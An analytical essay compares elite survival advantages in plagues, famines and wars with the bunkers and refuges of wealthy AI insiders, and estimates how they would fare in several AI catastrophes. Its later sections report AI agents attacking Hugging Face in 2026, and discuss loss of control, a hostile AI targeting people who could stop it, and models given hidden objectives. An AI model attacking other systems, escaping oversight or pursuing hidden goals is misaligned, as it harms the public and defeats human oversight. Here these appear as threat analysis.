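Some of these numbers are uncertain. The Kristiania total is inferred from Frogner's death rate and its 25% advantage over the rest of the city. The 40% for Venice is Alfani's estimate for the whole Republic, which included a large mainland territory. For England in 1348–49, Brewminate's *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* gives a lower death rate of 23.6% for nobles who held land from the king, and cites a recent estimate of over 60% for the population. These would make the relative risk 0.39 instead of 0.54.

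### Does relative risk move towards 1?

In the table, the rich had a greater relative advantage in the deadlier events. Their relative risk of death averaged 0.84 in the three events that killed less than 1% of people and about 0.56 in the three plagues that killed more than a third. These averages leave out British officers, educated Cambodians and Amsterdam's Jews, who belong in a separate comparison because their deaths depended on military duty or on killers who chose their victims.

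This is a very weak test. Without the Blitz, the average for the mild events falls to 0.72. If the higher nobility replaced the tenants-in-chief as England's top group, its relative risk would fall from 0.54 to about 0.33. So the choice of top group changes the result about as much as severity does, and the groups range from a few hundred lords to a fifth of modern England. The three deadliest events were all plagues, so any pattern could reflect the disease rather than the death rate. The figures are evidence against the idea that wealth always stops helping once a third of the population dies, but they cannot show that it would keep helping in an event that killed 80%.

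Comparisons between plague epidemics give mixed results. Alfani and Murphy think that plague tended to kill the poor more often than the rich, except in particularly severe epidemics, such as those of the seventeenth century, which also killed many of the elite. That would support the idea that protection weakens as severity increases. But in England the landowners' survival advantage was larger in 1348–49 than in the milder epidemic of 1361–62.

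Relative risk should also rise for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose a disaster consists of many separate exposures, each equally likely to kill, and the rich face half as many as everyone else. If a share *S* of other people survives, the share of the rich who survive is the square root of *S*.

| Mortality of everyone else | Mortality of the rich | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.50 |
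| 50% | 29% | 0.59 |
| 90% | 68% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.91 |

In every row, the rich face half the danger that others do, but in the deadliest disasters that is still enough to kill most of them. On this model, England's tenants-in-chief had a little under half of the villagers' exposures. They were at least as well protected as the richest fifth of English neighbourhoods were during COVID-19, but more than a quarter of them still died.

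### The risk to a family

A person who expects to survive may still expect to lose a child or a partner. If each member of a household of four independently faces a 15% risk of death, the chance that all four survive is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. At 30% it is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. A rich family with a relative risk of 0.5 would face these risks if the disaster killed 30% or 60% of the population. For a wider circle of 12 parents, siblings and children, the chance that everyone survives is 14% at a 15% risk and about 1% at a 30% risk.

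People who live together share food, air, fleas and shelter, so their risks of dying are not independent. Historians have used this fact to identify diseases. One researcher applied the same binomial arithmetic to the number of deaths in each household during an epidemic in Colyton, England, in 1645–46. Alfani and Murphy report that the clustering of deaths pointed to bubonic plague.

Suppose infection enters half of all households and each person in an infected household has a 30% risk of death. The average risk is still 15%, but 62% of households of four survive intact, compared with 52% if each person faced that risk independently. About 0.4% lose all four members, eight times as many as with independent risks. Shared exposure therefore makes a family more likely to survive intact and also more likely to die out.

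Wealth can make this clustering worse. In the Italian town of Nonantola in 1630, people who lived in larger groups were more likely to die, according to research that Alfani cites. He takes this as a sign that the poor were at a disadvantage, since they lived in overcrowded homes, but a mansion full of relatives and servants also has many people who can bring in an infection. A rich family with several houses could split up, making it less likely that everyone died but leaving some members to face the danger alone.

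### What mattered more than severity

Dijon's richest taxpayers had no measurable survival advantage in the plague of 1400, while England's great landowners had a large one in a far deadlier plague. Something other than the death rate must explain most of the difference.

Warning helped people who could act on it. The flight from Tokyo after the firestorm of March 1945 probably saved many lives in the May raids. Years of warning helped Germany's Jews less, partly because other countries restricted their entry.

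Staying in a place the danger did not reach could protect people more than rank did. The court of Savoy found such a place in Cherasco. In the Black Death, about 80% of people died in Trento and 45% in nearby Verona, according to *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020). If a rich resident of Trento had the same relative risk as an English tenant-in-chief, his chance of dying would have been 43%, almost the same as an ordinary person's in Verona. But Jedwab and colleagues argue that differences between cities were largely due to chance. Milan suffered much less than Florence or Venice, and nobody could have predicted this.

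Alfani uses "territorial pervasiveness" to mean an epidemic's ability to infect communities of every kind across a large area. The plagues of the sixteenth century mostly struck towns, while the Black Death and the worst plagues of the seventeenth century also struck the countryside, at least in southern Europe. Very deadly epidemics tended to be widespread, so the effect of having no refuge can be mistaken for an effect of severity. The English landowners of 1348–49 are the exception, because they had a survival advantage although plague reached the whole country. They may have needed only to be in the right place for a few months at a time.

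Having food protected the better-off in Ireland when the potato crop failed, but it did little for England's well-fed monks in 1349, because the danger then was infection rather than hunger.

People with money also need others who will work for them. During COVID-19, professionals could stay at home because other people delivered food and ran the hospitals. Even after the Black Death, workers kept working for pay, though they demanded more. But having servants did not save Ottavio Maghino, the health official in Carmagnola. Someone who nurses a patient or buys the food can carry the disease home.

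Working government has the most mixed record as a protection. In 1656–57 the authorities in Rome used guarded cordons to keep plague out of some quarters of the city. England had no public precautions against plague before 1518, yet its landowners did well in 1348–49. Northern Italy had the most advanced health institutions in Europe by 1630, with permanent boards that watched for outbreaks abroad, but plague still killed about a third of its people. Its earlier success may have contributed to the high death toll. Some areas had not seen plague for 70 years or more, which Alfani and Murphy think may help explain why the epidemic was so deadly.

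Governments could also make the rich look safer by adopting measures that kill more of the poor. During Britain's cholera epidemic of 1832, the authorities sent 15,000 vagrants to prison, compared with 7,000 in 1825, although cholera could spread easily in crowded prisons. If such measures raised overall mortality from 4% to 5% while the rich still died at 2%, the risk of the rich relative to the whole population would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, but the number of rich survivors would not change.

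### What surviving elites kept

People whose wealth helps them survive a catastrophe may still lose that wealth. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in 2017 that large falls in inequality have required violent shocks, including world wars, the collapse of states and the deadliest pandemics. Alfani agrees that the Black Death reduced inequality but finds that very few other pandemics did.

After 1348, the richest tenth of Europeans lost control of 15 to 20% of all wealth, according to the Economics Observatory. Historians measure the change from property tax records with the Gini index, which is 0 if every household owns the same amount and 1 if one household owns everything. In Prato, near Florence, the index fell from 0.703 in 1325 to 0.487 in 1356. It fell much less in some places, such as the French city of Albi, where it went from 0.637 to 0.628. Prato's index had climbed back to 0.743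 by 1402, although it later settled below its pre-plague level.

The plagues of the seventeenth century killed a similar share of people in the places they hit hardest, but inequality barely changed. Plague killed about 59% of the population in Padua and 62% in Verona, with no visible fall in the inequality index. In Bergamo, where it killed 38%, the index fell from 0.723 in 1610 to 0.715 in 1640 and then rose. Cherasco, which escaped the plague, followed much the same trend as the infected cities. These records are usually decades apart, so they could miss a brief fall. Ivrea's tax records, which are unusually frequent, show one, but inequality there had risen above its old level by 1632.

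In a simple model of why mass death might hurt landowners, output is *Y* = *A R*^α *L*^β, where *R* is land, *L* is labour, *A* is technology, and α and β add up to 1. If land and labour each earn what an extra unit would produce, the ratio of rent to wages is (α/β)(*L*/*R*). When half the workers die and the land remains, that ratio halves. If α and β are both 0.5, wages rise by 41% and rents fall by 29%.

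Wages rose across much of Europe after the Black Death. Governments tried to hold them down by law but soon had to repeal many of these decrees. In the seventeenth century, however, wages in Milan did not rise after plague killed 46% of its people. Alfani argues that the epidemic reduced the demand for labour as well as the supply. It killed skilled workers and the merchants who organised production. Survivors moved their money from industry into land, and competitors in northern Europe, where plague had killed fewer people, took their customers. He admits that much of this account is hypothetical.

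Employers could also use force to keep wages down. Epidemics and conquest may have killed more than 80% of the people in parts of Mexico, but wages there stayed flat throughout the sixteenth century. Scheidel thinks this was probably because the Spanish forced people to work. Mass death therefore raised wages only where workers were free to bargain and employers still had a use for them.

**Inheritance.** In 1348 most of Europe divided estates among several heirs. So many owners died at once that large properties broke up, and many people inherited land or houses they could not use. Their sales let poorer survivors buy property cheaply, often for the first time. Mass death can also concentrate property, because one survivor may inherit from several relatives, but this effect was evidently weaker in most places with good records.

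Many rich families in Italy learned from the experience and adopted the *fideicommissum*, a legal arrangement that passed a fixed set of properties undivided from each generation to the next. By 1630 the largest fortunes had this protection, so a death in the family no longer had to break them up. An elite that has been through one catastrophe may therefore be better at keeping its wealth in the next, although the arrangement did nothing to keep family members alive.

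Rich people who survive do not necessarily become poorer when inequality falls. The Black Death left buildings, tools and land intact, so there was more property for each survivor. Suppose that the richest 10 of 100 people own 65 of 100 farms, or 6.5 each. Half the population then dies, and the richest five of the 50 survivors own 48 farms, or 9.6 each. The top tenth's share has fallen by 17 percentage points, but if rents fall by 29%, as in the model above, each member's income is slightly higher than before. English landowners did worse than this example suggests. Scheidel reports that their income from land fell by 20 to 30% in the first half of the fifteenth century, though the greatest lords managed to keep their position. The example also depends on property that remains useful without many people, which is true of a field but might not be true of shares in a company.

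Poverty can fall after mass deaths even if no wealth is redistributed. In the Republic of Venice, the share of households with no property fell from 3.9% in 1600 to 2.3% in 1650. Alfani thinks the main reason was probably that the poor were more likely to die, since wages had not risen and the largest fortunes were intact.

A class can keep its wealth while many of the families in it disappear. Over the two generations after the Black Death, Scheidel writes, three-quarters of England's noble families were left without heirs, though battle and ordinary infertility must have ended some of these lines. Their land passed to other owners, some of whom became the elite that appears in later tax records. Comparing only the wealth of the top tenth before and after the plague would miss this turnover, because it counts a fortune the same way whoever owns it.

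## What protection can wealthy AI insiders buy?

Several leaders of AI and technology companies own remote land, emergency supplies or underground rooms that might help them survive a disaster. Some reports of these preparations are based on planning documents or the owners' own statements, while others rely on a single witness or a guess. Later articles often present all of these claims as equally certain.

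### Documents, statements and rumours

The best-documented shelter belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. In December 2023, *Wired* published an investigation of his 1,400-acre compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. According to TIME's summary, the plans included an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet with its own energy and food supplies, behind a metal door filled with concrete. When Bloomberg asked him a year later whether this was a doomsday bunker, Zuckerberg said no and compared it to a basement (Smith, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound*). His spokesperson told TIME that the county encourages homeowners to build shelters. The county began offering a tax break for hurricane-resistant rooms about twenty years earlier.

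Ron Hubbard, who sells bunkers in Texas, gives a different account in Baxter's *Apocalypse now?*. He claims that he designed Zuckerberg's shelter, that it covers about 2,000 square feet and cost $2 million at most, and that it is labelled a storm shelter in the plans. Hubbard has a business to promote, and his figures conflict with those in *Wired*. The $270 million that some articles give as the bunker's price is an estimate for the whole compound, including the land. Whatever Zuckerberg intended, a strong room with its own food and power would be useful in many emergencies besides a hurricane.

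Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, became a citizen of New Zealand in 2011 after spending only 12 days there, rather than the usual requirement of about 1,350, according to RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality*. In 2022 the local council refused him permission for a complex near Wanaka because it would have spoiled the landscape. The application described accommodation for Thiel and his guests, with buildings set into the hills, though newspapers called it a bunker. RTÉ also reports that Thiel told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he would flee to New Zealand by private jet in a major disaster. More recently he paid $12 million for a villa in Buenos Aires, which *The New York Times* described as a "Plan B", according to blue News' *Wie sich die Tech-Milliardäre auf den Weltuntergang vorbereiten*.

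Thiel's citizenship may protect him more than a bunker would. A country can keep foreigners out in a crisis, as many did with German Jews in the 1930s, but will usually still admit its own citizens.

In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land at Big Sur in California that he could fly to. Dupré reprints the list in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*. In 2023, Business Insider reported, he told an audience that he had "structures" but not a bunker, and that "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In 2025 he said on a podcast that he had heavily reinforced concrete basements, which he still did not call a bunker, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping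 bombs again'*.

Altman's 2023 remark is useful because he has emergency supplies but doubts they would work against AI. He was probably thinking of an AI that escaped human control. His antibiotics and gas masks suggest he expected such supplies to help in a pandemic or an attack.

The evidence about Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, is weaker. He reportedly told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." The remark first appeared in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* and in an extract in *The Atlantic*. The extract, as quoted by Slashdot, attributes the account to a researcher who was present. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that neither Sutskever nor OpenAI responded to a request for comment. Hao does not report that a bunker was built. Sutskever's reason for wanting one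 was that governments would want the technology badly enough to endanger the people who made it. On this account, he wanted protection from other people, and a bunker could plausibly provide some.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told *The New Yorker* his guess that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have "apocalypse insurance". An early report of this was domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017). Hoffman knows many of these people but did not count them. His definition was also broad enough to include anything from an elaborate bunker to a discreet property in another country, according to Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando* (2026), so a holiday home in New Zealand might qualify. NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* reports that an estate agent told CNN none of his clients say they are preparing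 for the end of the world, though people with such plans might not tell an estate agent.

News from 2026 adds little about AI insiders. In November the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported on the preparations of Altman, Zuckerberg, Thiel and Elon Musk. RBC's *Техномиллиардеры Цукерберг, Альтман и Маск готовятся к возможному концу цивилизации из-за ИИ* (2026) summarizes the report and says Altman is stocking up on weapons, gold and medicine, which closely matches his list from ten years earlier. Omni's *AI-miljardärer tycks vänta på jordens undergång*, another summary, includes the investor Marc Andreessen's planned Californian city for 400,000 people, which is too large to count as a private refuge.

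*I miliardari della tecnologia costruiscono bunker, per paura delle loro stesse creazioni* (Abgottspon, 2026) reports a claim by the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff that the founder of a social media company was deleting his traces from the internet in case a future AI held them against him. Rushkoff did not name the founder, so nobody can check the claim.

Less wealthy insiders can buy some protection too. Fortitude Ranch, a 50-acre compound in West Virginia with bunkers and stockpiled supplies, charges between $2,000 and $20,000 to join. A senior engineer at an AI company could easily afford that, as could other well-paid professionals, such as dentists.

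### What a shelter must do

How long a shelter has to work depends on the danger outside. *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now* (Mendoza, 2024) cites American government scientists who say that people a mile or more from a nuclear explosion have about 15 minutes before radioactive fallout arrives. They may then have to stay indoors for a day or two. An epidemic lasts much longer. Plague stayed in Eyam for 14 months, and COVID-19 vaccines took about a year to arrive.

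The table compares the needs of a short stay with those of a long one. The food estimate assumes 2,000 calories a day, mostly from grain.

| Need | Two days | A year or more |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Closed doors and windows | Filters, fans and power to run them |
| Water | A few bottles per person | A well or a treatment system, with a pump |
| Food | Tins | About 200 kg of dry food per person, or a working farm |
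| Power | Torches and batteries | Large fuel stores, or wind, solar or geothermal equipment |
| Medicine | First aid and current prescriptions | Drugs that have not expired, and someone who can treat a broken leg or an infected tooth |
| Waste | Buckets with lids | A sewage system that keeps clear of the water supply |
| Repair | None | Tools, spare parts and people who can use them |

An ordinary basement can meet the two-day needs, and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advises people to use one. This is why many experts see little point in a private nuclear bunker. The people Mendoza interviewed disagreed about how much any shelter could do, although her article's headline calls bunkers "basically useless" in an atomic blast. Jeffrey Schlegelmilch, who directs a disaster-preparedness centre at Columbia University, said going inside a large building could save lives if only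 a few weapons exploded. Sam Lair, a researcher on nuclear weapons, thought a war might be more survivable than people expect but its aftermath would be uglier.

So a bunker would be most useful, compared with a basement, in a longer emergency, but many bunkers are not equipped for one. Hubbard's larger models can supply filtered air for 30 days, which is more than enough for fallout but would have covered only the first month of the plague at Eyam. People who live far enough from strangers don't need filtered air in an epidemic, so a farmhouse with a year's food and no visitors could be safer than one of these bunkers.

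Some developers of private shelters promise much more. Survival Condo, in a former missile silo in Kansas, has sold apartments for about $3 million. Its developer, Larry Hall, says it has food and fuel for 75 people and could run indefinitely on hydroponic vegetables, farmed fish, and wind and geothermal power. The journalist Evan Osnos spent a night there and described these claims in Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, but one night can't show whether the shelter could sustain people indefinitely. The Conversation describes an earlier trial of closed-system living that ended, according to one of its crew, in infighting and malnutrition. Hall believed he could improve on it.

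Long stays are difficult because every system has to keep working. If each of the seven systems in the table has a 95% chance of lasting a year without outside help, the chance that all seven last is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Over three years it falls to 34%. Not every failure would be fatal, and spare parts would improve the odds, but the owner has to guess which parts will break.

People can also reduce what they need. Steve Huffman, the head of the discussion site Reddit, told Osnos that he had eye surgery because depending on glasses or contact lenses would put him in danger after a collapse. Someone who needs insulin or dialysis has no similar fix. Good health would be an advantage in a bunker, as it was during the COVID-19 pandemic.

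### Refuges and islands

Researchers on refuges have mostly asked how humanity could avoid extinction, not how one rich family could survive. In 2015 the philosopher Karim Jebari proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges where people would live all the time. The occupants would not need warning of a disaster because they would already be inside when it began. Nick Beckstead argued in the same year that purpose-built refuges would make a difference in only a narrow range of disasters, because many disasters would leave survivors elsewhere anyway, and submarines, government bunkers and remote communities already act as refuges to some extent.

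Beckstead's objection matters less to an AI insider whose aim is to survive personally. Humanity might recover even if only a remote tribe survived, so a refuge may add almost nothing to humanity's chance of survival, but it could still save its owner.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island countries as refuges from extreme pandemics, and Australia, New Zealand and Iceland came out best. Australia and New Zealand also did well in their later study of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. A country has farms, hospitals, power stations and people who can repair them, so it avoids many of the problems of a bunker. The court of Savoy benefited in a similar way when it took refuge in Cherasco, a working town.

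These results support buying a home in New Zealand more than building a bunker in California. But ordinary New Zealanders would have most of the same protection without paying for it, and a rich foreigner has to get there before flights stop or the border closes. Local people may also object. The council at Wanaka turned down Thiel's plans, and protests in French Polynesia helped to end a Silicon Valley scheme for a floating city off its coast.

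### Guards, staff and neighbours

Rushkoff objects to private refuges mainly because their owners would depend on other people. In 2017 five very rich men invited him to a desert resort to talk about technology. He told WBUR (2022) that they spent most of the hour asking how to keep control of their guards once their money was worthless. One had already arranged for a dozen former Navy SEALs to come to his compound when he gave the signal.

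*Step this way and escape the apocalypse* describes a meeting at which rich men considered locking up the food with combinations only they knew, making their guards wear disciplinary collars, or using robots instead of guards. Rushkoff advised them to treat their guards as friends now, and they rolled their eyes. He is the only public source for this meeting and has never named the men, so it may not represent what most rich people think. Whether or not the story is accurate, armed guards could force an owner to reveal a combination, and making them wear collars would give them a reason to try.

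Guards also have families. If 12 guards each bring three relatives, the shelter has to support 48 extra people. Food that would last the owner's family of four for five years would last all 52 people less than five months. More people also make it harder to keep out an infection. If 1% of the population is infected when the doors close, a group of four has about a 4% chance of including an infected person, while a group of 52 has about a 41% chance. Testing and quarantine would lower both figures.

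Leaving guards' families out of a bunker would save food but make the guards less reliable. During the Cold War, the US government secretly built bunkers for politicians and their aides but not for their families, according to 99% Invisible's *The Doom Boom*. Some of those officials might have refused to go in without their families. A company building a bunker for its leading scientists would also have to decide whether to admit their families.

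Guards are harder to keep if money stops buying things. In Calcutta in 1943 money still bought food, so rich families could presumably still pay their servants. The men Rushkoff described were imagining something closer to besieged Leningrad, where money bought very little. In a disaster that kills a tenth of the population but leaves banks and courts working, an employer could probably keep guards by paying them.

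For more severe disasters, the best reply to Rushkoff is close to his own advice. An owner could live among a small group of people who already know one another, have their families with them and share control of the supplies. They would have little reason to remove the owner, because the food would already be partly theirs. An owner with useful skills would be safer still, although a community short of food may value a nurse or an electrician more than a machine learning expert.

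Such an owner would give up some power by sharing food and decisions with 50 people, which may be why the men rolled their eyes. But the shared-fate argument depends on whether AI insiders expect to survive, even if they lose control. Rushkoff's objection is stronger against the hope of staying rich and powerful than against the hope of staying alive.

Neighbours are harder to satisfy. Rushkoff told Baxter that "successful prepping is a team sport" and that neighbours who are not surviving will break into the bunker. Hiding the bunker might help, but reporters found out about Zuckerberg's shelter even though his workers reportedly signed strict confidentiality agreements. A remote site has fewer hungry people nearby, but also fewer doctors and mechanics.

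Robots could in principle replace guards and workers who might rebel. But no one seems to have publicly demonstrated robots that can guard, farm and repair a compound for months without human technicians. The robots would also need spare parts from factories that might have closed. In an AI catastrophe, a hostile system might also be able to take over the robots inside the compound.

This reply could become stronger with time. The progress in AI that makes a catastrophe more likely may also produce more capable robots, and AI insiders might be able to buy them before anyone else. An owner who needs 50 people today might need 10 with them.

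### Would insiders know first?

Most of these preparations help only people who reach them in time. AI insiders see new systems before the public does, so they might notice a danger early enough to leave. Sutskever's reported plan to have the bunker before the release of AGI depended on this. The survivalists Osnos interviewed also expected to have time, because they thought society would break down gradually and they would leave once they no longer felt safe at home.

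OpenAI's experience in July 2026 is evidence against relying on early knowledge. Between 11 and 13 July, some of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. This was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July.

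One incident cannot show how much warning a catastrophe would give, and a company might notice a larger event sooner. But a week is a long time in some disasters. Most of the people killed in the bombing of Hamburg died in a single night, and a rider with a week's warning in 1348 could have outrun the plague.

Insiders do not all have the same information either. An engineer testing a system may understand a problem days before the company's investors hear of it. But that engineer would also be among those best able to fix it, so colleagues would want them to stay. Ottavio Maghino's duties kept him in Carmagnola in much the same way.

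Warnings can also be false. In 2018, people in Hawaii spent 40 minutes looking for shelter after a mistaken alert about an incoming ballistic missile. Suppose AI companies have two alarming incidents a year, and one in twenty is the start of a disaster. An insider who leaves for a month after every incident will spend a sixth of their time away, and on average 19 of every 20 trips will be unnecessary. But an insider who waits for proof might be unable to leave because the airports have closed.

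Owning more shelters only partly helps. Hubbard says billionaires often prefer a cheaper bunker at each of their homes, so that they are never far from one. A nearby bunker could save someone from a fire or fallout, but they would still have to travel to reach a distant refuge such as New Zealand. Living permanently in a safe place, as people would in Jebari's refuges, would avoid the need to travel. An investor could do that fairly easily, but an executive or engineer might have to give up the job that provided the early information.

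## Which AI catastrophes could wealthy insiders survive?

A remote house full of food could save an AI insider in some catastrophes but not in others. The table gives a rough relative risk for insiders in five cases, compared with their country's general population. The ranges are judgements based on similar past events, because no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened.

| Catastrophe | Closest past events | How wealth could help | Insiders' relative risk |
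|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Black Death, COVID-19 | Early isolation, masks, food stores | 0.3–0.8 if people notice it early, about 1 if they do not |
| Nuclear war and famine | Hiroshima, Bengal, Leningrad | Distance from targets, food, a home abroad | Below 0.4 if the war is far away, no range if it is not |
| Long failure of power, water and payments | Leningrad | Stores, generators, wells | No range possible |
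| Mass loss of income | Bengal, Ireland | Property that still earns money | Below 0.4, or above 1 if political killings follow |
| Hostile AI system or faction | Cambodia, Amsterdam | Connections, early escape | 0.8–1.7, but no range for insiders who could resist |

### An engineered pandemic

AI companies treat an engineered pandemic as a real possibility. In 2025, several of them released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also cites experts who think novices would still struggle to get the materials and do the laboratory work. In April 2026, an international group of experts warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, in a statement cited by *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*.

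*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. At that rate, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 14%.

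Most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly after a trial measured how much models from mid-2025 helped people with laboratory work, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. A trial of newer models might produce a different result. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would kill about one person in 80,000 worldwide, so none of these figures is an estimate of the chance of losing a large share of humanity.

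Insiders would have the best prospects if the disease spread quickly but made people visibly ill. According to *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), the worst biological attacks could do as much harm as the Black Death. In that epidemic, England's great landowners died at about half the villagers' rate, and the higher nobility at about a third. Unlike a medieval lord, a modern insider could wear a respirator and work from a remote house. But people had masks and remote work during COVID-19 too, and the least deprived fifth of English neighbourhoods still had two-thirds of the average death rate. The range of 0.3 to 0.8 comes from these figures.

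An insider's own mask would not protect the workers who supply power and food. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) warns that stockpiles and factories probably could not supply enough protective equipment for these workers. Patel and colleagues want the US government to stockpile reusable respirators for them. RAND, an American research organisation, warns of cascading failures if these workers go unprotected. In a pandemic as deadly as the Black Death, many of them might stay at home, and insiders would then have to live on what they had stored.

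A disease that spread widely before anyone felt ill would remove most of the insiders' advantage. If one person in five had already caught it when a family of four went into isolation, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of the four was infected. Insiders might catch it sooner than most people, as affluent travellers did when COVID-19 reached Santiago. Patel and colleagues propose searching wastewater from ten major international airports for signs of unknown pathogens. This could warn everyone, but it would be most useful to people who had somewhere to go.

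Patel and colleagues also consider a pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment. Living far from other people would not be enough protection, because the pathogen would be in the surroundings. People would need shelters that keep the air pressure higher inside than outside, so that air enters only through filters. A bunker with 30 days of filtered air would not be enough. Designers still have to build and test prototypes of the shelters. No past epidemic is a useful comparison, so it isn't possible to estimate a range.

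### A nuclear war and the famine after it

AI could contribute to a nuclear war by giving leaders bad advice in a crisis, or by taking military action that nobody intended. Four researchers at RAND examined six ways AI might lead to war and concluded that AI probably would not directly trigger a major war. They argue that leaders usually try to contain crises and that nuclear weapons discourage attacks.

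Hunger could kill far more people than the explosions. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the planet for about a decade. The table gives results from simulations of climate, crops and fisheries that assume a world population of 6.7 billion.

| War | Killed directly | Without food at the end of the second year | Share of the population without food |
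|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest war | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India and Pakistan, largest war | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The simulations assume that countries stop trading food and use up their stores in the first year. They also assume that each country then gives as many people as possible enough to live on, and the rest nothing. Real governments would probably distribute food less efficiently, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser could reduce harvests further. But the simulations also leave out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little light, which could save lives.

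In a distant war, an insider's country could matter more than their wealth. In one of the simulations, a medium-sized war between India and Pakistan leaves more than 900 million people without food. The United States would still have almost as much food as before if it stopped exporting and gave people half the grain it normally feeds to animals. An insider in California would then be safe from hunger mainly because most Americans were, much as Danes of every class were safer from influenza than Indians in 1918. If food became scarce within America, the better-off would have the same advantage as in Ireland, so the table gives a relative risk below 0.4.

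A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cut the US food supply by about 99%. A person eating 200 kg of dry food a year would need two tonnes to last through the decade of cooling afterwards, and a shelter with 52 people would need more than 100 tonnes. Harvests in Australia and New Zealand would suffer much less, but both countries would probably receive many hungry refugees.

An insider would first have to survive the explosions, which would depend mainly on where they were at the time, as it did in Hiroshima. Many AI insiders work in San Francisco or other large cities. One at the office might die in the first hour while a colleague in New Zealand might face little danger, so a single range of survival odds for both would be meaningless.

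Government decisions could also matter more than money. If people everywhere shared food equally, ate the grain now fed to animals and wasted nothing, there would be enough for everyone even after the largest simulated war between India and Pakistan. Without trade, 2.5 billion people would have no claim to any of that food. A government trying to feed its own population might ration food by occupation, as Leningrad did, and confiscate private stockpiles.

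### A long failure of power, water and payments

Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI has so far mainly made familiar kinds of attack faster or larger, and nobody knows whether it will help attackers more than defenders. Critical systems might also break down without an attack. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes growing risks from failures, misjudgement and overreliance as people put AI into more of these systems.

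The nearest historical case to an AI catastrophe that shuts down basic services is Leningrad in the winter of 1941–42, when the plumbing failed and money bought very little. Insiders would depend on what they already had at home, such as a well, a generator and a year's food. Most of their wealth is probably in shares and bank accounts, which they could not spend without a working payment system. Bengal's landlords were better placed in this respect, because they owned land and could borrow against it.

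Survival would depend heavily on how long the failure lasted. According to A. Nobody, bunkers still rely on outside labour and manufacturing, so a billionaire in one would just be the last to die if civilisation ended. That would be true only if the failure were permanent. If engineers restored power and water after nine months, a household with a year of supplies could live on them until then.

Leningrad's residents were under siege, whereas people in a modern blackout might be able to drive to a region that still had power, if any did. There are also no reliable death rates by class for the siege. Wealth would clearly help for the first few weeks or months, but the evidence is too thin to give a numerical range.

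### Mass loss of income

If AI did most work more cheaply than humans, many people could lose the wages that pay for their food. The evidence so far points to much smaller effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses research from before December 2025, reports no effect on overall employment and some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in jobs such as writing. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will replace the lost ones.

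Suppose an office worker earns $3,000 a month and the family's food costs $600. If competition from AI cuts the wage to $400, the whole wage buys only two-thirds of the food the family needs. An AI company's investors could grow richer at the same time, because the company would be selling the work the office worker used to do. The investors would be in the same position as the Bengali farmer who had rice to sell when its price tripled.

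Money should protect insiders best in this case. The better-off had a relative risk below 0.4 in Ireland, and the figure might be well under 0.1 in an orderly country with clean water and antibiotics.

The harvest would also be intact, unlike in Ireland. A government could prevent famine by taxing AI companies and giving people money for food, so mass starvation would require a political failure as well as an economic one. Poorer countries without large AI companies might have nothing comparable to tax.

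Insiders' advantage could disappear if hungry people blamed them, as politicians in Bengal blamed grain hoarders. A campaign like the Khmer Rouge's could put insiders at greater risk than other people.

### A hostile AI system or faction

Insiders' knowledge could make them targets of an AI system or a group trying to remove anyone able to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It judged that current systems could not yet cause this but were improving in relevant abilities. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, after that judgement, but the attack did not meet the definition because it lasted only a few days.

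People could also use AI to seize power. The same safety report describes the concern that someone who tampered with a model's development could give it hidden objectives and secretly influence what it did. Nobody has established whether this would work in practice, and some researchers expect security measures to prevent it. If it did work, AI insiders might be the people best placed both to do it and to expose it.

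Historical relative risks range from 0.84 for the highest class of Amsterdam's Jews to 1.7 for Cambodian men with an educated sister. Money could still pay for a flight or a hiding place. Friends outside the targeted group could hide someone from a human faction, as some did in Amsterdam, but they could do much less against an AI that threatened everyone.

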